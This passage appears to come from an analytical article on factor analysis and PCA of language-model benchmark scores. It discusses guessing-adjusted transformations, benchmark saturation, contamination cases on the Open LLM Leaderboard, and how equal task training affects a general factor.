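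These models assume that the curve has roughly the right shape and that answers to different questions are independent once the abilities are known. The second assumption fails if sibling language models share mistakes for reasons other than ability. The curve above rises to 100%, but even a perfect model scores less on a benchmark with errors in its answer key, so a model at the real ceiling appears to have room to improve.

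### Kearns's four models

Kearns wanted to combine this curve with a factor model, but the available software could not fit both at once. The solution was to solve the curve for ability and transform the scores before the analysis:

transformed score = b + (1/a) × log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]

The transformation stretches the ends of the scale, where the original curve is flat. On a test with four options and a = 1, a rise from 60% to 65% adds 0.27 to the transformed score, a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.77, and a rise from 26% to 31% adds 1.86.

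Kearns then fitted four five-factor models to the 19 BBH subtasks, using raw or transformed scores, with and without language model size as a predictor of the factors. The table reports fit as RMSEA, and a lower value means the factor model reproduces the covariances better.

| Scores | Model size included? | Shares of the leading factors | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
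| Raw | Yes | not reported | 0.089 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

Kearns mainly compares the first model with the last, and concludes that including model size shows the dominant factor to be illusory. But the last model also uses transformed scores, and the third model, which transforms the scores without adding size, shows that the transformation accounts for the change. It splits the 72% factor into factors of 41% and 37%, and adding size then changes the shares by no more than one percentage point.

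The constants a and b only shift and stretch each subtask's column, which has no effect on correlations. Size therefore can't influence the factor structure through them, even though Kearns also used this curve to predict scores from size. Only the logarithm and the guessing level can change that structure.

Adding size to the transformed scores does improve the model by another measure. It lowers the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743. This is good evidence that size helps predict the factors, but not that it caused the split. The new factors are also about as closely related to size as the old dominant factor. After the transformation alone, size explained 37% to 53% of the variance in each of the three leading factors, compared with 47% for the old one.

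The shares also depend on rotation. In the opening example of two mathematics and two reading benchmarks, the two factors account for 62% and 38% of the variance they explain together. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives one factor for each subject and changes the shares to 50% each, with no change in fit. Kearns does not name the rotation, but the thesis counts covariances between factors among the parameters, so the factors were probably free to correlate. If the 41% and 37% factors correlate strongly, a general factor could still underlie both. The transformation also preserves the order of the models on each subtask, so the average rank correlation of 0.64 should stay about the same.

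### Are Kearns's new factors levels of difficulty?

The second factor in the raw scores accounted for 16% of the shared variance and had its highest loadings on harder subtasks, such as tracking objects that people swap. This looks like a difficulty factor. If curvature were the only cause, the transformation should have removed it, but a factor with similar loadings remained and accounted for 14% of the shared variance.

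Kearns interprets the three leading factors as separate capabilities. The first covers simple counting and parsing, the second logical steps and an intuition for meaning, and the third reasoning over several steps. Scores on the three factors begin to rise at successively larger model sizes. Separate capabilities could develop in this order, but easy, medium and hard levels of one ability would show the same pattern.

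The transformation may not have removed all the effects of difficulty. It magnifies random errors in scores near the guessing level, and it is undefined for scores at or below that level. Kearns does not explain how the analysis treated those scores.

Some guessing levels also look too low. Kearns merged three versions of the swapping task, with three, five and seven objects, and lists the merged task as having seven options. A model that guesses would average 22.5% across the three versions, not the 14.3% that seven options imply. The same problem affects a subtask on putting objects in order.

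Those versions can separate the two explanations because they require the same skill at different levels of difficulty. If all three load on the third factor when entered separately, that factor probably reflects a skill. If the three-object version loads with the easy subtasks instead, the factor mostly reflects difficulty.

### The change of benchmarks in 2024

By mid-2024, models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were reaching the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC (school science questions). Hugging Face cited this, along with contamination and errors in the tests, as a reason for replacing all the leaderboard's benchmarks. The replacements included MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and only the hardest of the five levels of MATH.

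The new tests moved many models from near the ceiling to near the floor. Qwen2 72B Instruct led the first ranking with an average of 43.02 out of 100 after the adjustment for guessing. Llama 3 70B Instruct was second with 36.67, but its adjusted GPQA score was only 4.92. This corresponds to a raw score of about 29%, while random guessing would score about 25%.

Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report on the change. Part of the reshuffle came from scoring. A few models that had scored zero on GSM8K because of the old answer format did well on MATH, while others with high GSM8K scores fell almost to zero. The averages are not comparable either, since the first version used raw scores, as staff confirmed in answer to a question from Abulaphia, in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*

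### How common saturation is now

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They define a benchmark as saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that any model has reached. For each benchmark, they took the gap between the first and fifth best scores and divided it by the standard error of that gap. If R is the result, then

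saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. An index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

These counts depend heavily on how the standard error accounts for the number of questions. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If the top scores on a test with 10,000 questions are 92% and 88%, they calculate the standard error as if the test had 100 questions, and the index is 0.41. With the full 10,000 questions, the gap is more than nine standard errors and the index is practically zero. Using the full number for every benchmark left their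 order much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. Using the full number can only lower the index, so 29 is probably a generous count.

Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula used to measure saturation. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

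For factor analysis, the main limitation is that the index covers only five models. A benchmark on which the top five are tied can still separate the thousands of weaker models on an open leaderboard, and its correlations there may be sound. Saturation matters more in a sample of recent commercial models. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it is just as high when the top five are tied at 30% as when they are tied near 100%. Akhtar and colleagues call the first case stagnation and note that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

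### Comparing factors when the tests change

The set of benchmarks that still separate models changes over time, so Krakauer calls it a "moving battery". Either keeping the old tests or replacing them affects the size of the general factor.

Suppose four benchmarks all correlate at 0.8. The first eigenvalue is then 3.4, or 85% of the variance. If one benchmark saturates and its correlations with the other three fall to 0.3, the first eigenvalue drops to 2.75, or 69%. If a researcher then replaces the saturated benchmark with a harder one that correlates at 0.8 with the others, the share returns to 85%. The general factor appears to weaken and recover, although the relations among the underlying abilities never changed. Krakauer's falling percentages come from the same four benchmarks in every period, so saturation could lower them in this way.

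Because the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard share no benchmark, nobody can compare Ilić and Gignac's loadings with Kearns's test by test. But a researcher could take the models scored on both versions, calculate each one's general-factor score from the old benchmarks and again from the new ones, and correlate the two. A high correlation would suggest that both sets of tests measure much the same general factor. A low one would be harder to interpret, because many of the shared models date from before the change, when the old tests were close to saturation and GPQA scores were close to chance.

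## Contamination and training on benchmark material

A model can score well on a benchmark because of contamination, meaning that its training data included the benchmark's own questions. Its score can also rise because its developers trained it on similar practice questions or used benchmark scores to choose among versions of the model or its training data. All three can change the correlations between benchmarks, because their extent and the benchmarks they affect differ between developers.

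The line between a leaked question and a practice question is not always clear. In *Brainstorming*, a discussion about the Open LLM Leaderboard, xxyyy123 accepted training on mathematics problems to teach a skill, but objected to training questions that merely change the numbers in a test question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, short of training on the test data. For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining data partly by testing alternatives on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

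### Which way a leak moves the factors

Suppose two benchmarks are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and a leak raises the scores of a fifth of the models by 2 standard deviations on both. By the two-group formula, the leak adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 0.64 to the covariance and to each variance, so the correlation rises from 0 to 0.64/1.64 = 0.39. If the benchmarks instead correlate at 0.7 and the same models gain on only one of them, the covariance stays at 0.7 while one variance rises to 1.64, so the correlation falls to 0.7/√1.64 = 0.55.

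With four benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, the result depends on how many of them the leak affects:

| Benchmarks on which a fifth of the models gain | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.10 | 0.30 |
| one | 2.88 | 0.52 |
| two | 2.85 | 0.66 |
| three | 3.07 | 0.57 |
| all four | 3.45 | 0.18 |

A leak therefore strengthens the general factor if it covers every benchmark, and weakens it if it covers only some.

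On the Open LLM Leaderboard, gains from tuning varied widely across benchmarks. A user in the same discussion listed the largest gain by any fine-tune of Mistral 7B over the original on each benchmark: 35.3 points on GSM8K, 30.6 on TruthfulQA, 13.1 on ARC, 5.1 on HellaSwag, 4.2 on WinoGrande and 1.1 on MMLU. These figures include gains from legitimate tuning. The best results may also come from different models, so they do not show that the same models gained on both GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

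Kearns argues that many flawed benchmarks can still give a good estimate of an ability by the law of large numbers. This holds when a leak affects only one benchmark, because common factor analysis gives each benchmark its own error term. But the method assumes that errors on different benchmarks are unrelated. If the same models have seen questions from two benchmarks, the measurement errors in their scores on both are correlated, and the shared error can appear as a spurious factor.

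### TruthfulQA questions in two training datasets

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, leaderboard users reported that the popular tuning datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar contained TruthfulQA prompts. Anyone could check this for Nectar, which labels the source of each example.

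One participant listed ten suspect entries from the leaderboard's top 20. Eight were either LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, which its maker had tuned on Nectar, or models apparently derived from it. The model pages for two of the eight no longer existed, so the participant was relying on memory. The other two were SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct and a fine-tune of it. The suspicion about them proved wrong on this point, because SOLAR's developers had used a copy of UltraFeedback with the TruthfulQA prompts removed.

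Hugging Face staff tested the listed models, reported that they were contaminated with at least TruthfulQA, and said the models would be flagged. The testing tool was unfinished, so the dataset overlap is firmer evidence than the test result. Nobody measured how many points the leak had added. One user guessed that the true average of go-bruins-v2.1.1, one of the eight, was about 66 rather than 75.

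### The suspicion about Marcoroni

The evidence against Marcoroni-7B-v3 was weaker. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, rishiraj traced the model to a merge that included una-cybertron-7b-v2. Staff had flagged version 3 of una-cybertron for contamination but not version 2, although rishiraj said both shared a dataset. Another user had found it suspicious that Marcoroni scored 5 points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it came from. Some users also suspected a GSM8K leak.

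Marcoroni later disappeared from Hugging Face without being officially flagged. Staff explained that they usually don't flag deleted models. Neither the missing flag nor the deletion establishes whether the model was contaminated.

By then, people had used Marcoroni in many merges. One participant traced Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B back to it through two Marcoro14 models, and called both "definitely contaminated". Even if this ancestry is right, any contamination they inherited from Marcoroni is no more certain than contamination in Marcoroni itself. mlabonne, who made both Beagle models, nevertheless agreed that all the models under discussion should be flagged, and started rebuilding from cleaner ones. fblgit, who made the Cybertron models, replied that a few GSM8K samples could not add two points on ARC.

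### Turdus and a deliberate leak

A leak on one benchmark can change scores on others. Hromada (2024) produced the model *Turdus* by training NeuralMarcoro14-7B on about 1,200 modified WinoGrande questions with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. Training made one pass over the questions for Turdus and two for a sister model, Garrulus, which UDKai describes as "intentionally contaminated".

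| Benchmark | Before | After one pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 71.42 | 73.38 | +1.96 |
| HellaSwag | 87.59 | 88.56 | +0.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.64 | 67.11 | +1.47 |
| MMLU | 64.84 | 64.52 | −0.32 |
| GSM8K | 70.74 | 67.70 | −3.04 |

The average of these five scores rose by only 0.2 points, but the changes in individual scores could affect a factor analysis. If many models had received this training, it would have raised the correlations among ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA and lowered their correlations with GSM8K.

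Some of the changes may be due to chance. With 1,319 questions, a GSM8K score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The 3-point fall is probably real because the two models are close relatives and should make many of the same errors, but the gains on ARC and TruthfulQA are less certain. Hromada also did not train a comparison model on the same number of unrelated questions, so some of the changes could come from DPO in general.

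People soon merged Turdus and Garrulus into other models. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every 7-billion-parameter model with a higher average than NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. He listed merges of the two models by name, and staff flagged those merges. The original leak is certain because its maker published it, and the merges' pages documented their ancestry. How much of the effect survived merging is unknown. A user in the thread argued that Turdus had itself inherited contamination from its ancestors. If so, the "before" scores in the table were already too high.

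### From one leak to many rows

Contamination in a single model may barely change the correlation between two benchmarks, but the correlation can become large if many other models on the leaderboard are derived from that model. Suppose two benchmarks are uncorrelated across 100 models, and contamination then raises one model's scores by 2 standard deviations on both. The correlation rises only to 0.04. If people then add 24 merges of that model that inherit the full gain and otherwise vary like the other models, the correlation reaches 0.39. If each merge inherits only half the gain, the correlation is 0.15.

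If questions from two tests leaked into the training of a family of 25 models, the score matrix would show 25 differently named models with unusually high scores on both tests. A real ability shared by the family would produce the same pattern, so low scores across the family on fresh questions would be better evidence of a leak than the pattern alone.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same additional training for a benchmark before comparing them, rather than trying to identify which models had already been trained for it. They studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

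One study estimated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. At equal compute, newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Every model was then trained for three passes on task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, neither difference was statistically significant. In a more detailed analysis, the remaining differences were −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2 points.

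Older models gained much more from training on the task data than newer ones did. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained only some of the older models on this data, they recreated a gap like the one between old and new models, and the gap disappeared after they trained all the models further. Rankings also changed, with the average model moving 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU.

Newer models' advantage on MMLU probably does not come from memorised test questions. In MMLU, the model sees four options and answers with a letter, whereas the leaderboard's standard versions of ARC and HellaSwag compare the probabilities a model assigns to each full answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had no significant advantage on these standard versions, but a large one when the questions were rewritten in MMLU's format. When they scored MMLU by the probability of each full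 answer, the advantage nearly disappeared. The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions, which does not necessarily mean they had more knowledge.

A factor analysis of the first Open LLM Leaderboard could therefore separate MMLU from ARC and HellaSwag partly by question format. The second version did not fully solve the problem. Hugging Face chose GPQA and MuSR partly because it considered them free of contamination, but newer models still scored higher than older ones on both at equal compute, and the same training on multiple-choice questions removed the gaps. On MMLU-Pro and MATH, training reduced the gaps by only 19% and 33%. The training data may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro, since most of the questions had only four options.

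### Would equal practice shrink the general factor?

In principle, the adjustment could either strengthen or weaken the general factor. Newer models had an advantage on both MMLU and GSM8K, which strengthens the correlation between the two benchmarks, so removing this advantage should weaken that correlation. But developers also train their models for some benchmarks more than others, and removing those differences should strengthen the correlations.

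In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tuned each of 61 models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 tuned models. They ran a PCA on the benchmark scores before and after tuning. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and the second's fell from 13% to 7%. Among Qwen models alone, the first component's share rose from 74% to 93%.

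If all 24 benchmarks correlated equally and had equal variances, these shares would correspond to an average correlation of 0.69 before practice and 0.85 after. The benchmarks also ranked the models more consistently after practice. The average Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

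Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single factor dominates what they call model potential, and that the smaller components in ordinary scores may reflect differences in practice. This is the best available evidence on the question, and it suggests that uneven practice hides a general factor more than it creates one. But equal practice also changes other things:

- Many small models score near the level of guessing before practice. Lifting them off that floor would raise correlations by itself.
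- The sample mixes base and tuned models, and the extra training probably narrows the gap between them.
- The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component rises with training compute. Some of the 86% therefore reflects the wide range of models.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the tuning itself had created the agreement. They ranked the untuned base models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. Tuning is therefore unlikely to have created the order of the models, though model size could explain much of the agreement.

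### The missing comparison

These experiments adjust for practice rather than for leaked questions. Kearns names contamination as a problem for benchmarks but excludes only models with incomplete results. No study appears to have repeated a leaderboard factor analysis without contaminated models, so nobody seems to have measured how much contamination affects published factors.

Such a study would be difficult because there is no complete list of contaminated models. Hugging Face staff said testing every model would take too much computing, since they had not saved the answer probabilities the tool needed. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes other ways to detect contamination, such as searching the web for test questions, rewording them, or asking a model to fill in missing parts. It also cites MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU rebuilt to avoid contamination,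 on which scores fall and rankings change. The change in rankings matters more for factor analysis, because an equal fall for every model would leave the correlations unchanged. But new questions can also change rankings by testing slightly different things.

### Practice as a source of real ability

Practice may also teach a model something useful. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training, which organisers did not ban after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. If practice on many kinds of problems also makes a model better at new kinds, the resulting correlations reflect a real shared ability, and removing them would be a mistake. Staff in xxyyy123's discussion also pointed out that a contaminated model is not necessarily a bad one.

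Equal scores after equal training do not show that the newer models' advantage was narrow, because the 600,000 mathematics examples may have taught older models the same skill that newer ones already had. For MMLU, the change of format is good evidence that the advantage was narrow, but there is no comparable evidence for GSM8K.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a method that gives models much less new information. Each model was first trained by reinforcement learning on one question with its answer, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, with rewards for responses that matched the model's own most common answer. Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B tuned for reasoning led their base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the lead almost disappeared, which suggests that the base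 model already had most of the ability. However, the scores from before this training came from the original papers, so different test settings may account for part of the 27 points.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, kept its lead after the same preparation. Its training therefore seems to have added more than familiarity with the tests. All the benchmarks were mathematical, however, so the result does not show that the gain extends to other subjects.

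## Principal component analysis or factor analysis

Krakauer and Epoch AI analysed leaderboards with PCA, while Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Haznitrama and colleagues used common factor analysis. The two methods often group benchmarks in similar ways, but they produce different percentages of variance explained and support different conclusions.

### The two models in matrix form

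Kearns writes both models for a matrix B, which is the score matrix turned on its side, with a row for each of p benchmarks and a column for each of m language models. The factor model, x = Lf + e for a single language model, becomes

B = LF + E

L has p rows and k columns, one for each factor, and F has k rows and m columns. E has the same shape as B, and the factor model assumes that its errors are unrelated to the factors and to one another. An "error" is anything that a benchmark does not share with the others, including chance, formatting quirks, and any real skill that only one benchmark tests.

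PCA uses the equation

B = WT

Each column of W holds the weights of one component, and T holds the language models' component scores. With all p components, this equation is exact for any data. To condense the data, a researcher keeps only the first k columns of W and the first k rows of T, whose product approximates B.

Kearns interprets PCA as a factor model with E set to zero. *Neural and Genetic Bases for Human Ability Traits*, a study of cognitive tests, gives a less strict description, in which PCA assumes the same error variance for every test and factor analysis estimates one for each. Separate estimates are useful on a leaderboard because a benchmark with 200 questions has much more chance error than one with 14,000.

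If the factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the factor model also makes a prediction about the correlation matrix R:

R = LLᵀ + Ψ

Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns swapped, and Ψ has the error variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loadings alone must reproduce every correlation between two different benchmarks. Suppose four benchmarks all correlate at 0.3. A single factor with loadings of 0.55 reproduces these correlations, because 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.3. The first principal component has loadings of 0.69, which would imply correlations of 0.475.

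The loadings differ because the two methods put different numbers on the diagonal of the correlation matrix. PCA keeps the 1s, while factor analysis replaces each 1 with the benchmark's communality, the share of its variance that the factors explain. *An Overview of Statistical Data Analysis* (2019) describes the most common starting value, the share of a benchmark's variance that the other benchmarks together can predict. In the example this is 0.17, so the largest eigenvalue of the altered matrix is 0.17 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.07, which gives each benchmark a new communality of 1.07/4 = 0.27. Repeating the calculation gives 0.29 and then 0.30, where it settles. This procedure, which Haznitrama and colleagues used, is called principal axis factoring.

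### Why the percentages differ

When p benchmarks all correlate at r, the first eigenvalue in PCA is 1 + (p − 1) × r. Dividing by the total variance, p, gives

share of the first principal component = r + (1 − r)/p

share of a single common factor = r

The extra (1 − r)/p is variance specific to individual benchmarks, which still enters the weighted sum. If four benchmarks are uncorrelated, the first component accounts for 25% of their variance, while a common factor accounts for none.

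| Benchmarks | First component, r = 0.3 | Single factor, r = 0.3 | First component, r = 0.8 | Single factor, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47.5% | 30% | 85% | 80% |
| 12 | 35.8% | 30% | 81.7% | 80% |
| 44 | 31.6% | 30% | 80.5% | 80% |

The gap shrinks as the researcher adds benchmarks, and it is small when the correlations are high, as on most leaderboards.

Some researchers instead report a factor's share of the communal variance, which is the variance that all the factors explain together. For the four benchmarks that correlate at 0.3, a single factor accounts for 30% of the total variance but 100% of the communal variance. Kearns reports two similar percentages that have different denominators. The dominant factor accounted for 72% of the communal variance, and the first principal component accounted for at least 73% of the total variance in every run of a later test.

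Krakauer describes the first component's 90% share of the variance in five benchmarks as "consistent with" the 66% that Ilić and Gignac found. By the formula, 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.875, so a single common factor would account for about 87.5%. The use of PCA therefore accounts for only about 2.5 of the 24 points between the two figures, and Ilić and Gignac's use of a bifactor model accounts for about 7. The other 14 or 15 points reflect differences in the models and benchmarks, so the two results are not really consistent.

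The conversion brings the results of two other studies closer together. Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance in ten benchmarks. The corresponding first component would account for about 77.5%, close to the 79.4% that Zhu found in data from the same company.

Published loadings need a similar check. Krakauer's, which range from 0.44 to 0.46, are the weights in the first component, so they cannot be compared directly with the loadings above 0.76 that Haznitrama and colleagues report. The eigenvalue is 4.5, and multiplying the weights by its square root gives loadings of 0.93 to 0.98.

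### Why the first component has loadings of one sign

Krakauer also takes the positive loadings of all five benchmarks on the first component as confirming a general factor, but positive loadings are inevitable when all the correlations are positive.

The variance of a weighted sum is the total, over every pair of benchmarks i and j, of wᵢ × wⱼ × rᵢⱼ, where the w's are weights and rᵢⱼ is the correlation. Suppose some weights are positive and others negative. Each pair with opposite signs then subtracts from the variance. Making all the weights positive leaves their squares unchanged, so they still add up to 1, but turns every subtraction into an addition. The sum with the most variance must therefore have weights of one sign. (Software may print them all as negative, which means the same thing.)

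The share of variance is not inevitable in the same way. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay on intelligence testing, generated 1,000 random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. With six tests, the average was 43%. Leaderboard factors account for clearly larger shares. But by the formula above, a large share mostly reflects a high average correlation, so it is not separate evidence for a single ability.

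Gaps between strong and weak models can be equally misleading. Schonemann (1992), in *Extension of Guttman's Result From g to PC1*, showed this for normally distributed test scores with positive covariances. If a researcher splits the test-takers into a high and a low half along the first component, the average gap on each test is exactly proportional to that test's weight, because the other components average zero in both halves. Finding that strong language models lead weak ones most on the benchmarks with the highest weights would therefore reveal nothing new about a general ability.

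### A model that the data can reject

Data can contradict a one-factor model. If one factor produces all the correlations between benchmarks, the correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For any four benchmarks, the correlation between 1 and 2 times the correlation between 3 and 4 must then equal the correlation between 1 and 3 times the correlation between 2 and 4.

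In the earlier example with two mathematics and two reading benchmarks, the correlations are 0.7 within a subject and 0.2 between subjects. The two products, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, are unequal, so one factor cannot account for the correlations. PCA still gives a first component on which every benchmark loads at 0.72.

With more factors, researchers usually judge a factor model by how closely it reproduces the whole matrix. Burnell and colleagues' three factors accounted for 82% of the variance in their data, but according to Kearns, their model had an RMSEA of 0.26, far above the usual limit of 0.10. Kearns attributes the poor fit to the small sample of 29 language models. Three principal components could also have accounted for most of the variance, but PCA would not have revealed the poor fit.

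Good fit does not establish that the factor is a single ability. *g, a Statistical Myth* describes a counterexample that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson published in 1916. Suppose there are thousands of independent, equally important skills, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If test 1 uses a share f₁ of the skills and test 2 a share f₂, they have about f₁ × f₂ of the skills in common, and their correlation is

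f₁ × f₂ / √(f₁ × f₂) = √f₁ × √f₂

This is a product of two loadings, just as in a one-factor model, although no general ability exists. To produce the average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data, each benchmark would have to draw on about 79% of the skills. Such a high share is plausible because most benchmarks require a model to read a question, recall facts and reason about them.

### Predicting scores from principal components

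The best-known use of PCA on benchmark scores is in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which aims instead to predict how stronger models would do on new tasks. Ordinary scaling laws predict performance from training compute, but model families differ in how efficiently they use it. The paper therefore replaces compute with principal components of existing benchmark scores.

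Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, HumanEval and XWinograd, a multilingual set of WinoGrande-style questions. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. They interpret these three as general capability, reasoning and programming. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explained over 90% of the component's variance.

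Their prediction for a new task is

score ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's component scores, the β's are weights for the task, α is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Ruan and colleagues typically estimated the weights from 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the 30 others. The components predicted scores much better than compute did on four tasks where performance had seemed to jump suddenly with scale. In a separate analysis of tuned models, the components also predicted GPT-4's results on agentic tasks from those of weaker models. The researchers published their formulas before testing them on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts were reasonable overall, though a little off for arithmetic problems with plain prompts.

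The 80% is not directly comparable with shares from standardised scores, because Ruan and colleagues subtracted each benchmark's average but did not divide by its standard deviation. They reasoned that most scores already lay between 0 and 1. But benchmarks on the same scale can still have very different spreads, and PCA gives more influence to those that vary more. If two unrelated benchmarks have standard deviations of 20 and 5 points, the first component accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of the variance, compared with 50% after standardising. In their data, HellaSwag scores ranged from about 27% to 89%, and TruthfulQA scores only from about 32% to 60%.

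None of this makes the predictions worse. Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because that number predicted most reliably across tasks, a sensible rule for forecasting. Their work also shows why variance specific to one benchmark can be worth keeping. HumanEval was the only programming test, and it received a large weight in the predictions for agentic tasks. A factor model would have put any programming skill that only HumanEval measured into its error term.

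Cai and colleagues criticise the approach for giving each model family its own scaling coefficients, which they say leads to poor fit and weak predictions. Their criticism mainly applies to predictions from compute, since the formula above uses only component scores. Their model adds a guessing level and a separate noise level for each benchmark.

### Kearns's test on held-out subtasks

Kearns argued that factor scores should predict new tests better than principal components, because PCA mixes the quirks of the observed benchmarks into its estimates of ability. To test this, Kearns withheld each of the 19 BBH subtasks in turn and estimated five factors and five components from the other 18. Kearns then regressed scores on the withheld subtask on these estimates, using the 80% of language models that scored lowest on it, and used the regression to predict the scores of the top 20%.

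| Predictor | Mean squared error, lower 80% | Mean squared error, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Factor-based estimates | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

Both methods did much better than model size alone. The factor-based estimates had the lower error for the top 20% on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

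Kearns reports that the difference between 1.156 and 1.473 was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That p-value matches a test that treats the two sets of errors as independent samples. A paired test is more suitable because both methods predicted the same subtasks. On the published errors, it gives p ≈ 0.18, which is stronger evidence of a difference but still not significant.

About 70% of the total difference comes from one subtask, Temporal sequences, on which the errors were 5.879 and 10.087. Without it, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99.

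The test also does not isolate the effect of choosing PCA over factor analysis. The factor-based estimates came from model size and from scores transformed by the guessing-adjusted curve, while the principal components came from raw scores, as in Ruan and colleagues' work. Kearns then used each in a linear regression to predict transformed scores, which probably favoured the factor-based estimates. Kearns's conclusion that the choice of PCA was "flawed" is therefore too strong. A fairer comparison would apply both methods to the same transformed scores and leave out model size.

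### Which conclusions need a factor model

PCA is a good choice for condensing a table, ranking models or predicting new scores. It needs no assumptions about errors and, as *A positive mood, a flexible brain* (2016) notes, has a single optimal solution that software can calculate directly. For overall rankings, a factor model would rarely change much. If one factor produces all the correlations, its share of the variance in first-component scores is

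p × r / (1 + (p − 1) × r)

This is 63% for four benchmarks that correlate at 0.3, but 98% for twelve that correlate at 0.79.

Claims about what benchmarks have in common require a factor model. Suppose three benchmarks correlate at 0.7 and a fourth is unrelated to them, perhaps because its scores mostly reflect answer formatting. PCA gives eigenvalues of 2.4, 1, 0.3 and 0.3. The second component consists entirely of the fourth benchmark and accounts for 25% of the variance, so it could be mistaken for a second ability. A factor model needs only one factor and assigns all of the fourth benchmark's variance to its error term. A factor model is also needed to estimate how much of a benchmark's variance is specific to it and to test whether one factor is enough to explain the correlations.

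Factor analysis is harder to compute reliably than PCA. The software has to search for the loadings and error variances, and with small samples or too many factors it can return impossible values, such as a negative error variance. PCA would still produce a normal-looking result from the same complete table, so a researcher who used only PCA might not notice that the data were too weak to support the factors.

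## The number of factors, their rotation and their names

A researcher who has chosen a factor model still has to decide how many factors to keep and how to rotate them. The same score matrix can yield one general ability or several separate skills, depending on these choices.

### Rules for keeping factors

The simplest rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a factor accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. But the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always average 1, so chance puts nearly half of them above 1 even when the benchmarks have nothing in common. With 19 unrelated benchmarks, the rule would keep about nine factors when it should keep none. Testing more models would move the eigenvalues closer to 1, but almost half would still be above it.

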